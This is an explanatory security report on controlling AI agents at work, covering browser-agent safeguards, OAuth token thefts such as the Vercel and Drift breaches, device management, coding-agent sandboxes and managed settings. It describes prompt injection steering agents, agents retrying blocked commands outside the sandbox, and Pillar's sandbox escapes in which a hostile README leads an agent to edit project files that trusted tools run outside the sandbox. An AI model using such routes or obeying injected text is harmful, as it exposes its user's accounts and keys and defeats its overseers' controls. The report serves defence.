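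Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, or signs in with a saved password. The model never sees the password. The agent should also pause before it makes a purchase, sends a message or takes any other consequential action. Parker says only that it "will try to pause", since recognising such an action takes judgement. Human approval isn't a firm barrier either, because the testers in Anthropic's coding study rarely refused a dangerous command. Chrome's prompts may work better if they are rare and concern familiar actions such as payments.

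Google also generates malicious test sites to attack its own agent and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches.

### What an employer can add

A separate browser profile is the cheapest control, and it works with any vendor's agent. The employer creates a profile for the agent and signs in only to the accounts that the task requires, preferably ones with few rights. If an injected instruction then sends the agent to the developer's personal mail, the agent reaches a login page. The profile must not contain the developer's saved passwords or sync with her usual profile. Single sign-on, where one work login opens many company systems, can undo this separation without anyone noticing, so the agent needs its own restricted single sign-on identity. A separate profile also doesn't stop the agent from reading files on the laptop if it has other tools that can do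 so.

An employer can further restrict the agent to an allowlist of a few sites. If the agent runs as an extension, the employer can set the allowlist with the same policy fields used for the grammar checker. For a built-in agent, the employer needs the browser maker's own administrative settings. Comet and Atlas are separate programs, so the employer has to control whether anyone can install them. An administrator who has dealt with only one of these cases may still have agents running in the others.

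Choosing sites for the allowlist takes some care, because even a reputable site can carry hostile text in reviews, shared documents and support tickets written by strangers. An allowlist works best when the agent reads public pages in one session and handles confidential accounts in another. Chrome's per-task limits are meant to provide the same separation without requiring an administrator to foresee each task.

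A remote browser protects the laptop better because the agent's downloads and any malicious code stay on the remote machine, which the operator can delete after each task. It does not add protection for accounts the user has signed in to there. This hardly matters for research on public websites, which needs no login. For work in company systems, the employer has to decide whether it trusts the provider with live sessions and whether it can do without its own record of the sites visited.

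### Should employers ban AI browsers?

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in Thurrott's *Gartner*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the reasons, beginning with default settings that put convenience before security. Gartner was also worried about prompt injection and about agents entering credentials on phishing sites. It expected agents to make expensive purchasing mistakes through faulty reasoning, and employees to have agents complete their security training.

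Gartner's advice was less absolute than that quotation suggests. The report's title included "for Now", and Particle.news' *Gartner Urges CISOs to Block AI Browsers Over Security Risks* describes an exception for organisations that complete a rigorous risk assessment and impose strict controls. Gartner still wanted enforced rules of use, limited privileges for the agent and active monitoring in those cases.

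Opponents of a blanket ban consider it unsustainable and would assess each AI service on its own risks. They have a practical point, because staff can get round a ban with a personal profile or a home computer, and a ban on certain browsers misses agents installed as extensions or added by an update to a browser the company already uses. Google Cloud presents the critic and the site limits as protection for companies that use auto browse, the Chrome feature that carries out tasks on the web. Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but the controls it describes are the kind Gartner asked for.

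It is unclear whether Gartner has revised its advice. New evidence since December 2025 is mixed. The injection rates Anthropic measured fell steeply, which weakens the argument that every browser agent is too easy to hijack, but tests in June and July 2026 found that several popular AI browsers still were. Neither result does much to address Gartner's other concerns. An injection filter won't catch a purchasing mistake or stop an employee from delegating a training course to an agent, and sending page content to a cloud model is a risk even without an attack.

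The case for blocking is therefore strongest for AI browsers that staff install themselves and sign in to with their everyday accounts. A company that can give an agent its own profile, a short list of permitted sites and a low-privilege account has good reason to let the agent work on public pages. Mail, payments and administrative consoles call for more caution, since a single successful injection could expose private messages, move money or change who has access. A company that can't enforce those limits would do better to follow Gartner's advice for now.

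## How can connecting an AI tool to a work account lead to a breach?

When a developer gives an AI tool OAuth access to their work mail, the tool's maker stores tokens that let its servers open the mail. An attacker who breaks into those servers and copies the tokens can open it too. The breach at Vercel in 2026 began this way. Running a browser agent in an empty profile, where nobody has signed in, keeps that agent out of the developer's mail but doesn't protect against stolen OAuth tokens.

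### From the consent screen to the refresh token

Suppose the developer signs up for an AI tool that turns her files and messages into presentations. When she clicks "Connect Google", the tool sends her browser to Google with the tool's identifier and a list of the scopes it is requesting. Google asks her to sign in, if she hasn't already, and then shows a consent screen. The screen describes each scope in ordinary language, so a scope with the technical name `gmail.readonly` appears as permission to read her email.

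If she agrees, Google sends her browser back to the tool with an authorisation code. The code expires quickly and gives no access by itself. The tool has to send it to Google over a direct connection and prove that it is the application that started the process. A tool on a web server does this with a secret that it shares with Google. A program on a laptop can't keep a secret this way, because anyone with a copy of the program can inspect it. Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* describes another method, in which the program generates a random value, called the code verifier, for each attempt. The program sends Google a value derived from the verifier at the start and the verifier itself at the end, so someone who intercepted only the code couldn't complete the exchange.

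In return for the code, Google issues an access token and, if the tool needs lasting access, a refresh token. The tool attaches the access token to each request for mail or files. The access token usually lasts an hour, after which the tool uses the refresh token to get a new access token. Google's process also has the tool check which scopes it received, since a user may grant fewer than the tool requested.

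The refresh token is the most valuable part to a thief. A stolen access token stops working after about an hour, but a thief can use a refresh token to get new ones for months. If the tool runs on a web server, the thief usually also needs the tool's shared secret, though an intruder on that server may find both. Some services issue a new refresh token at each use. If someone presents an old one, the service can cancel all the refresh tokens in that series, because reuse suggests that two parties hold copies.

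### Multi-factor login and password changes

Multi-factor login requires something besides the password, such as a code from a phone. Google asks for the code on the sign-in page, before the consent screen. When a tool later presents an access token, Google checks the token but doesn't ask for a code, because the tool has to work when the developer isn't there. An attacker who has the token therefore doesn't need the password or the code.

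Changing the password cancels only some tokens. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, it cancels the access and refresh tokens of applications that use mail scopes. But programs built on Apps Script, Google's scripting service, keep their access even if they read mail, and some mail connections continue until the current access token expires. An expired password doesn't cancel any tokens until the user changes it.

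Grants without a mail scope can survive a password change. Nylas, an integration company, confirms this for calendar-only tokens in *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*. In *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016), Google said it had dropped a plan to cancel more kinds of tokens for business customers and would cancel only mail-related ones. A password change may therefore cut off a tool that reads mail and files but not one that reads only files.

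Microsoft's rules also depend on the event and the type of token. Microsoft says its identity service, Entra ID, can cancel refresh tokens after credentials change or after an action by the user or an administrator. As at Google, tokens stay valid when a password merely expires. Even after an administrator revokes a user's access, an application that already has an access token can use it until it expires, according to Microsoft. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes how some Microsoft 365 services shorten this delay with continuous access evaluation, which can end access soon after a password is reset or an account is disabled.

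After a suspected theft, the safer course is to revoke the application's grant itself and change the password as well.

### The breach at Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. Context.ai is a much smaller company that makes AI tools. In June 2025 it released AI Office Suite, a consumer product in which AI agents helped build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. The agents could also act in a user's other applications through a service run by another company, which Context.ai does not name.

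Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. Context.ai wrote in its *Security Update* of 19 April 2026 that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Context.ai, Vercel's own settings appear to have allowed this. One employee trying a consumer product could therefore give an outside company broad access to a corporate account.

In March 2026 Context.ai discovered an intruder in the Amazon cloud environment that hosted the product. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the product down. It didn't learn until April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. The theft happened before the shutdown, and closing a server doesn't cancel tokens already copied from it. Google accepts them until they expire or someone revokes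 them.

According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached an internal environment and moved through other systems to customers' environment variables. Environment variables are settings that a hosting platform passes to a customer's program when it runs, and they often contain database passwords and access keys for other services.

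Vercel's customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading its value back. The attacker listed and decrypted variables without that mark. Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had read sensitive ones. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) states in places that the unmarked variables were not encrypted in storage, but it also cites Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying that Vercel encrypts them all. Encryption made little difference, because Vercel's systems could decrypt the unmarked variables and the attacker had access to those systems.

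Neither company has explained how a stolen token led to control of the whole Google account. A token permits only what its scopes cover, and it doesn't contain the password. SlashID's *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* (2026) infers from the product's functions and press reports that the scopes probably covered files, calendars, the staff directory and reading Gmail. An attacker who can read mail may find passwords, access keys or links for resetting other logins. This would explain the attacker's next steps, but nobody has published the scopes.

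Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April. It published the identifier of Context.ai's Google application so that other companies could search for it, and warned that the theft might affect hundreds of users across many organisations. It brought in Google's incident-response firm, Mandiant, and notified the police. Working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, it confirmed that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes. Tampering could have spread the attack to the sites that use those packages.

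Vercel told affected customers to replace their exposed keys, and warned that deleting a project was not enough, because a stolen key would still work on the database or service that issued it. In a wider review of its logs, Vercel found a small number of additional victims, and a few accounts that attackers appeared to have compromised separately, outside Vercel's systems. Vercel has described those affected as a "limited subset" of customers without giving a number. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Vercel also decided to mark new variables as sensitive by default. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

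### Disputed and unconfirmed details

Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) reports that an infostealer called Lumma Stealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026. An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords and login sessions. The computer's browser history showed searches for and downloads of cheating scripts for the game Roblox, which are a common source of this malware. The stolen data included logins for Google Workspace and several developer services.

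Hudson Rock considers it "highly probable" that the attacker got into Context.ai through this infostealer infection, because Hudson Rock's database contains no other infection at the company. The infection is well documented, but the database may miss others, and Hudson Rock sells such data. Context.ai has not said how the intruder got in. Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and lists Context.ai's bulletin among its sources, but Context.ai's statement doesn't mention an infostealer.

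In remarks quoted in TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'*, Rauch later said that the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai, and that intelligence pointed to malware designed to find valuable tokens on people's computers. This is consistent with Hudson Rock's account but doesn't prove it. Controls on the employee's device might have prevented such an infection, but Vercel could not impose them on a supplier's laptops.

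According to The Hacker News, OX Security instead traces the breach to a Context.ai browser extension that the Vercel employee had installed and signed into with a work account. Google removed the extension from its store on 27 March. The extension had its own OAuth grant for reading Google Drive files, with a different identifier from the one Vercel published. The employee may have used both products. A company checking for exposure should search for both identifiers, since removing an extension doesn't necessarily cancel its grant.

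The dates are also uncertain. Trend Micro dates the entry into the employee's Google account to March, but the exact dates remain unpublished, according to *Vercel Context.ai OAuth Breach 2026* (Choda, 2026). One Vercel customer reported that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April about a leaked key that he said had existed only on Vercel. If he was right, at least one key was circulating nine days before the disclosure. Trend Micro cautions that this single report doesn't show when Vercel knew.

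A seller using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters asked $2 million for what they said was Vercel's data. People linked to the group denied involvement, Choda reports, and a Google analyst thought the seller was probably an impostor. Vercel has not confirmed the seller's claims to have source code and employee records. Rauch suspected that AI had greatly accelerated the attack because the attacker moved quickly and knew Vercel well, but a skilled person with good scripts might do the same.

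### Thefts from approved suppliers

Eight months before the Vercel disclosure, attackers used stolen tokens on a larger scale. Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on company websites. Its customers had connected it to Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records.

The Hacker News (2025), citing Mandiant's investigation, reports that the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025. The attacker later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into that environment or why the tokens were there.

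Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker exported large amounts of data, including support cases, from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys, which could give access to other systems. When the thefts became public, Mandiant had not seen anyone use those credentials in its investigations.

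Estimates of the number of victims differ. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Austin Larsen of Google counts "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Salesforce said the attack had affected a "small number of customers", and by September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected. The true number is probably between 22 and Larsen's figure, because some victims may not have disclosed the attack and some of the organisations Larsen counts may not have lost data.

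Salesloft at first said that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. But on 28 August Google reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

The thefts ended on 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's access and refresh tokens. A supplier or platform can cancel every customer's tokens at once, while customers would each have to learn of the theft first. Context.ai's users did not get this protection in March because the company had not yet realised that the intruder had probably taken tokens.

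In June 2026, an attacker used a compromised service account to break into the systems of Klue, which sells an AI platform for studying competitors. The attacker stole Klue customers' tokens for Salesforce, Google Drive, Slack and other services. The *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reports that more than a dozen organisations confirmed they were affected. They included the password manager LastPass and several security companies. Martin, writing for the site Salesforce Ben, likens the breach to the Drift thefts.

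The cases call for different controls. A rule against unapproved applications could have stopped the Vercel employee from granting access, but it would have done little for companies that had chosen Drift or Klue as suppliers, because they would have approved these tools. The damage to those companies depended on how much access the tokens gave, what secrets the data contained and how soon someone revoked that access.

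### Approving applications and limiting scopes

A Google Workspace administrator can decide what happens when someone tries to connect an application that the company has not yet assessed. Google calls these apps "unconfigured" and by default lets users connect any of them. The administrator can instead allow only apps that request no more than a user's name, email address and profile picture, or block them all. Either setting would have stopped a user from granting broad access to an unassessed AI tool. The current setting is worth checking because Google's *Review & manage third-party app access requests* describes unconfigured apps as blocked by default.

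Staff can then request an app, and the administrator can allow it, dismiss the request or block the app. If the administrator allows it, everyone in the same organisational unit can use it, so one person's request can give a whole department access to the app. In Microsoft's Entra ID, administrators can similarly stop users from approving apps themselves, or let them approve only low-risk permissions, and can review requests for the rest.

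An approved app doesn't have to receive everything it asks for. Google offers these levels of access:

- **Trusted:** the app can use all Google Workspace services, including those the company has restricted.
- **Limited:** the app can use only services that the company has left unrestricted.
- **Specific Google data:** the app can request only the scopes that the administrator has listed.
- **Blocked:** the app can't use any Google data.

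Marking a tool "Trusted" is the easiest way to get it working, but it removes the limit on scopes. "Specific Google data" is a better fit for an AI tool that needs one or two functions.

An administrator can also restrict an entire service, such as Gmail or Drive. Google then revokes the tokens of apps that the company has not approved for that service, and those apps stop working. This removes years of forgotten grants in one step, but it also breaks any unapproved tool that staff rely on, so the administrator should first check who uses what. For Gmail, Drive and Chat, the administrator can choose to restrict only the scopes that Google classes as high-risk. Staff could then still let an unapproved tool open a Drive file they pick, but not their whole Drive.

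Google also verifies apps that handle sensitive data and shows administrators which ones have passed. Verification helps identify careless or dishonest makers, but it can't guarantee that an honest maker will keep its tokens safe.

### A full mailbox or only outgoing mail

Suppose the developer wants an AI tool to email her team a project summary every Friday, from her own address. The tool could ask for the scope `https://mail.google.com/`, which covers the entire mailbox, or for `gmail.send`, which only lets it send messages. The summary would look the same either way. If someone stole the token from the tool's maker, the consequences would differ:

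| What the thief could do | Full mailbox | Sending only |
|---|---|---|
| Use the token without a phone code | Yes | Yes |
| Send messages in her name | Yes | Yes |
| Search years of old mail for passwords and contracts | Yes | No |
| Read a password-reset message from another service | Yes | No |
| Permanently delete messages | Yes | No |

With the full-mailbox token, the thief could request a password reset at another service, read the reset email and delete it before she notices. The sending token doesn't allow this, but the thief could still use it to send her colleagues a convincing request for money or a malicious link. Google classes both scopes as high-risk.

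Her employer could restrict Gmail's high-risk scopes for everyone and use the "Specific Google data" setting to allow this tool only `gmail.send` and the scopes it needs for sign-in. If the maker later added a feature that reads the inbox, Google would refuse the extra access until an administrator changed the setting. It would be safer still for the tool to send the summary from its own address, because it would then need no access to her mailbox.

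A narrow scope is enough for some tasks. A tool that sorts mail by sender can use `gmail.metadata`, which gives access to details such as sender and subject but not the text of messages. A tool that drafts replies has to read the messages, so an employer can instead limit the tool to staff who need it, or connect it to a shared mailbox that holds only customer enquiries.

### Finding and ending old grants

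Google's administration console lists the apps that have accessed company data, with the number of users and the scopes each app requested. After Vercel published the Context.ai identifier, administrators at other companies could search this list for it. New apps typically take 24 to 48 hours to appear, so a regular review finds existing grants but won't catch a theft within minutes. Administrators need separate monitoring to notice unusual use of a grant.

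Figures from security vendors are a poor guide to how many grants a company has. SlashID, which sells software for finding grants, writes that most organisations have dozens or hundreds of connected apps, but it cites no survey. Trend Micro estimates that 50 Vercel projects could hold 500 to 1,500 credentials, assuming 10 to 30 variables per project, but it cites no sample for that assumption. A company can get a more useful number by downloading its own list of grants.

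Automatic expiry removes some old grants. Google's refresh tokens can stop working after six months without use, according to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026). Microsoft's 2017 defaults set a limit of 90 days without use, but no maximum age for a token in regular use, according to Simons's *Changes to the Token Lifetime Defaults in Azure AD* (2017). Both limits depend on whether the application uses the token, so a tool that checks an employee's calendar every hour can keep its access long after she has forgotten about it.

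For this reason, Choda recommends giving every grant an owner and an end date, and revoking it when the user stops using the app or its maker reports a breach. An annual review might have missed the Vercel employee's grant, since the product was less than a year old when the intruder got in.

Revoking the grant stops further access but doesn't recover data the attacker has already copied. Larsen and colleagues advised Drift's customers to search their Salesforce data for passwords and keys and to replace any they found. Companies that keep such secrets out of support cases and email have fewer to replace.

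### Connectors for AI agents

A connector is the component that lets an AI agent use an outside service such as Gmail or Salesforce. When the developer adds a Gmail connector to her AI assistant, she sees the same consent screen, and whoever operates the connector receives the same kinds of token.

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server gives the agent a list of tools, such as "search mail" or "create event", and carries out the agent's calls. The server still needs a grant from Google to open anyone's mailbox. If the server runs on the internet, there may be a second, separate grant, because the assistant also needs permission to use the server. MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth and forbid the server from passing the assistant's token on to Google. If the developer disconnects the server in her assistant,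 it may therefore keep its access to her mailbox, so she has to check her Google account as well.

Each additional company in the chain is another place where tokens may leak. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, quoted by The Hacker News, points out that the recent breaches required no new technique for attacking AI. He thinks agents make an old problem worse because the companies that make them, which are often young and lack mature security, collect many broad access grants.

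An attacker who can't steal a connector's token may still use it indirectly, by misleading the agent through prompt injection. Requiring the developer's approval before the agent sends mail may stop this attack, but it has no effect on someone who has stolen the token and contacts Google directly. A narrow scope on the token limits both attackers, because Google enforces it on every request.

Some MCP servers run on the developer's laptop. This keeps her tokens off a supplier's servers, but the credentials are often stored in a file or setting on her disk, where an infostealer or another agent running under her account could read them.

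## What does a managed device add when agents run on it?

An employer that centrally manages the developer's laptop can do a lot to keep outsiders off it and to make stolen logins useless on other devices. Central management does less to restrict an agent already running on the laptop under her account. The employer depends mostly on settings the agent's maker provides to control the agent.

### What management enforces

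A managed laptop has a small program or profile that takes settings from a central service and reports whether the laptop complies. The employer can use it to set deadlines for security updates and to turn on disk encryption, which stops a thief from reading the disk of a laptop that is off. Encryption doesn't restrict an agent, because the operating system unlocks the disk for the developer and the agent runs under her account.

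Agents need updates as much as the operating system does. OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, have both fixed flaws in their sandboxes. A developer who puts off the update keeps the flaw, and her employer will notice only if it tracks which agents and versions are installed on its laptops.

Employers can also restrict laptops to approved software. This easily blocks a separate application like ChatGPT Atlas, but it can miss a command-line agent that runs in a programming language runtime the employer already permits.

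Endpoint detection software watches programs, file changes and connections, and raises an alert when they resemble an attack. A misled agent's actions may not resemble an attack. TechRadar's *Microsoft says OpenClaw is unsuited to run on standard personal or enterprise* notes that standard endpoint protection does not automatically block actions that use approved credentials. OpenAI therefore reads its endpoint alerts together with Codex's own logs. The alert shows that Codex did something unusual, and the logs show what the user asked for and which actions someone approved. An AI system prepares the analysis, and the security team reviews it.

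The employer can also require devices to meet certain conditions before they can access its systems. When the developer signs in, the identity service checks whether her laptop is enrolled, has a recent operating system and meets any other conditions. Google calls this context-aware access, and Microsoft includes it in Conditional Access. An attacker who has her password and a phone code would still be unable to sign in from his own computer. But these conditions apply to the laptop, so an agent running on a laptop that meets them gets in as easily as she does, even if the agent is following instructions from a hostile web page.

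### Tying a login to one device

After sign-in, a website accepts a cookie in place of the login, and an infostealer can copy that cookie. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains that software alone can't reliably prevent this theft on any operating system, because capable malware can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies. Google's Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) instead make the stolen cookie expire quickly.

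When the developer signs in to a site that supports DBSC, Chrome creates a pair of keys in the laptop's security chip. Chrome sends the site the public key, and the private key cannot leave the chip. The site issues a short-lived cookie, and each time Chrome needs a new one, it must prove it holds the private key. A thief who has copied the cookie can't do that, so he loses access when the cookie expires. Google reports a significant reduction in session theft for protected sessions but gives no figure.

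Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that the feature was on by default for Workspace users of Chrome on Windows. Administrators can't switch it off, but they can check the audit log to see when Chrome binds a session.

Coverage is patchier elsewhere. On Macs, Google has been introducing DBSC gradually since Chrome 147. Helme reports in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* that his own browser was in a comparison group and skipped the binding without warning. A browser without DBSC support continues with an ordinary cookie. Chrome does the same on a computer without secure key storage, according to The Hacker News' *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026). Each website also has to add support, and Google is still working on single sign-on, where a login at one site opens sessions at others.

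Microsoft has a similar feature, Token Protection, for apps that open company mail, SharePoint files or Teams. Entra Diff's *Token Protection* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that by August the feature was generally available for native apps on Windows, Macs, iPhones and iPads. Browser support was still in preview and unavailable on iPhones and iPads. It covered only web apps that manage Microsoft's cloud, so it did not protect people reading company mail in a browser.

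Neither feature covers an access key in an ordinary file, or an OAuth token on a supplier's server, like the ones the intruder probably took from Context.ai. Both are also designed to stop a thief working from another machine. An agent on the developer's laptop doesn't need to steal a cookie, because her sessions already work there.

### Why a local agent has its user's access

Desktop operating systems decide what a program may open largely by checking which user started it. A coding agent therefore gets the same access as the developer who starts it, and so does every command the agent runs.

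If the user has logged in to her cloud provider's command-line tool, the agent can run the tool without finding her keys, because the tool finds them itself.

The makers leave so much open because building software requires compilers, package managers, caches and settings scattered across the disk, and nobody can list in advance what a given project will need. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI rejected AppContainer, Windows' built-in isolation for apps, because it suits programs whose needs are known exactly beforehand.

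### What the sandboxes restrict

Coding agents therefore start with broad access and have the operating system remove part of it for each command. On macOS, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor use a framework called Seatbelt. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use a tool called bubblewrap, and Cursor mainly uses a kernel feature called Landlock. The limits apply to the command and to every program it starts.

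The vendors' defaults differ more than their methods do. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Cursor's *Run Modes*. WSL2 is Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

| Default for shell commands | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | On | On where the command can work inside it |
| Reading files | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
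| Network inside the sandbox | Each new site needs approval | Off | Open to a built-in list of developer sites |
| Windows without WSL2 | No sandbox | Own sandbox | No sandbox |

By default, none of the three stops the agent from reading the developer's private keys. Cursor added an option in October 2026 that makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the project. Claude Code can hide credential files from sandboxed commands, but it has no built-in list, so someone has to name each file.

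Even with the sandbox on, some activity stays outside it. In Claude Code, the tools that read and edit files follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the developer's full access. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. The agent may also ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. Depending on the mode, the user or a classifier decides whether to allow the retry, and a rule that already permits the command also permits the retry.

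If someone turns on the network in Codex without also enabling a separate proxy feature, which is off by default, commands can connect anywhere. Cursor's built-in list includes github.com, where anyone can publish code and text.

Sandboxing also means fewer permission prompts, which Anthropic found fell by 84% in its internal use. Testers in its later study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so removing those prompts probably reduces safety only slightly as long as the sandbox contains the agent.

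Windows took more work. Wiesen's first version for Codex needed no administrator rights, but it blocked the network only by giving programs false connection settings, so a program that ignored them could still connect. Windows Firewall could block traffic properly, but it couldn't block the agent's commands separately from the developer's own, because both ran under the developer's account. The later version creates separate local accounts for the agent's commands and blocks all outbound traffic from one of them. It needs an administrator once, for the set-up. OpenAI's documentation still lists an "unelevated" mode, so an employer with Windows laptops should check which mode they use.

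Microsoft is adding such limits to Windows itself. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes isolation for agent processes, with limits that administrators will set through Microsoft's identity and device-management services. In June, the feature was about to enter early preview.

### Settings that developers can't change

An employer that wants every developer to use the sandbox can deliver the settings through its device-management system. For Claude Code, a short version might look like this:

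```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/.ssh", "~/.aws"]
    }
  }
}
```

The first setting turns the sandbox on. The second stops Claude Code from starting where the sandbox can't run, which includes every Windows laptop without WSL2. The third stops Claude Code from retrying commands outside the sandbox. The last entry stops shell commands from reading two folders that usually hold access keys. It doesn't apply to Claude's own file-reading tool, so the employer needs a separate permission rule for the same folders.

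Anthropic says that with these settings in force, Claude Code ignores anything in a repository that would loosen the sandbox. Developers can still exempt a particular tool from the sandbox in their own settings files, and Anthropic offers no way to reserve that choice for administrators. These rules also don't cover commands that developers type themselves.

Codex has a comparable set of requirements that users can't override. They can force the sandbox on, forbid particular commands and block reading of chosen files. Administrators can install them on the laptop through device management or publish them from OpenAI's service. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, if administrators rely on the service alone, Codex runs without the rules when it has no valid saved copy and can't fetch them. Rules already installed through device management don't depend on that connection. On Windows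 without WSL2, a ban on reading certain files applies only to Codex's direct file tools, so a shell command could still open them.

A developer with administrator rights can probably edit or remove rules stored on her own laptop, and an agent that gains those rights could do the same. Managed settings therefore work best on laptops where people do their daily work without administrator rights.

### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

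In July 2026 the security company Pillar showed that a sandbox can work correctly and still fail to protect the laptop. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven findings in Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

Most of the findings involve the same flaw. The agent needs write access to the project folder to do its job. But the folder also holds files that control how the editor and other tools build, test or open the project, and those tools run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. If instructions in a hostile README lead the agent to change such a file, a trusted program may later act on it and run the attacker's command, even though the agent never left the sandbox. This used to cause less trouble because people wrote those files and colleagues reviewed them.

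A few findings had other causes. One sandbox allowed every action except those its maker had recognized as dangerous. One product treated a command as harmless because of its name, although the command could do harm with certain options. Agents in three of the products could also ask a background service with wide powers over the computer to do work that their sandboxes forbade.

The makers responded differently:

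- **Cursor** fixed all four findings that affected it.
- **OpenAI** fixed the flaw specific to Codex and paid a reward for a high-severity bug. It classed the report about the background service as informational.
- **Google** accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them as difficult to exploit. Pillar lists no fix for either. On the background service, the Gemini CLI team referred to its documentation.

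Pillar's summary lists the background-service finding as fixed. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) gives a more detailed account, in which only Cursor's product changed.

Pillar sells software that monitors these hand-offs between programs, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The fixes and the reward show that the makers took most of the findings seriously. Pillar reproduced the attacks itself and doesn't report that criminals have used them. Google justified its downgrade by arguing that the user would first have to fall for a trick or trust a repository with hidden instructions. Coding agents work in unfamiliar repositories every day, so that requirement isn't hard to meet.

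An employer can require at least Cursor 3.1.2 and Codex 0.95.0, the releases that Miner lists as containing the fixes. Updating isn't a permanent solution, because each new tool that reads settings from the project folder may bring back the problem. Claude Code and Codex block sandboxed commands from changing some of these settings files. For the rest, Pillar recommends requiring approval whenever an agent creates or changes a file that can start a program outside the sandbox.

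### Laptop, virtual machine or remote workspace

The developer could also move the agent off her everyday system. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own operating system, which can run on the same laptop. A remote workspace is a similar environment on a machine elsewhere, often one that the agent's maker operates. Suppose that an attacker takes control of the agent and no further sandbox restricts it:

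| What the attacker could reach | Everyday laptop | VM on the laptop | Remote workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her other files | Yes | Only folders she shares with the VM | No |
| Her browser sessions | Yes | Only if she signs in there | Only if she signs in there |
| Access keys | Any that her account can open | Any that she copies in | Any that the workspace receives |
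| The company's internal network | Yes, if the laptop is connected | Often, through the laptop's connection | Depends on where the workspace runs |

A VM's protection depends on what the developer shares with it. If she shares her whole home folder, the attacker gets her files and keys despite the VM. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* describes an escape from the VM as rare but not impossible.

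Coding agents don't use VMs by default for reasons of performance and convenience. Cursor's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* rejects VMs because they start slowly and use too much memory. Wiesen considered the disposable VM that comes with some editions of Windows, but Codex needed to work directly on the developer's copy of the project, using the developer's tools.

Remote workspaces can give the agent even less access. In OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, a set-up phase installs the packages the project needs and may use secret keys. Codex removes the keys before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user allows otherwise. In Anthropic's web version of Claude Code, a proxy holds the GitHub key outside the workspace. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the proxy adds the key to the agent's request only if the agent is sending changes to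 the right branch (a branch is a separate line of work within the repository).

This kind of isolation doesn't protect what is inside. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials. A harmful settings file could also take effect on the developer's laptop when she downloads the finished branch and opens it in her usual editor, so she should review such files as carefully as the code.

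The laptop's sandbox with managed settings is a reasonable choice when a developer supervises an agent working on her employer's code. An agent that runs unattended or works on strangers' code belongs in a VM or remote workspace with few credentials.

### The advice on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own machines. It can carry out complex tasks with little guidance, and users extend it with add-ons called skills. Its appeal depends on wide access to a person's digital life, which makes it hard for any employer to deal with.

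Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises against running OpenClaw on a standard personal or company workstation. For organisations that want to evaluate it, the guidance recommends a dedicated VM or a separate physical computer. The agent should have its own low-privilege credentials and access only to non-sensitive data, and the organisation should monitor it and have a plan for rebuilding the machine. Microsoft sells security products that it recommends for this purpose, but public authorities with no such interest reached similar conclusions.

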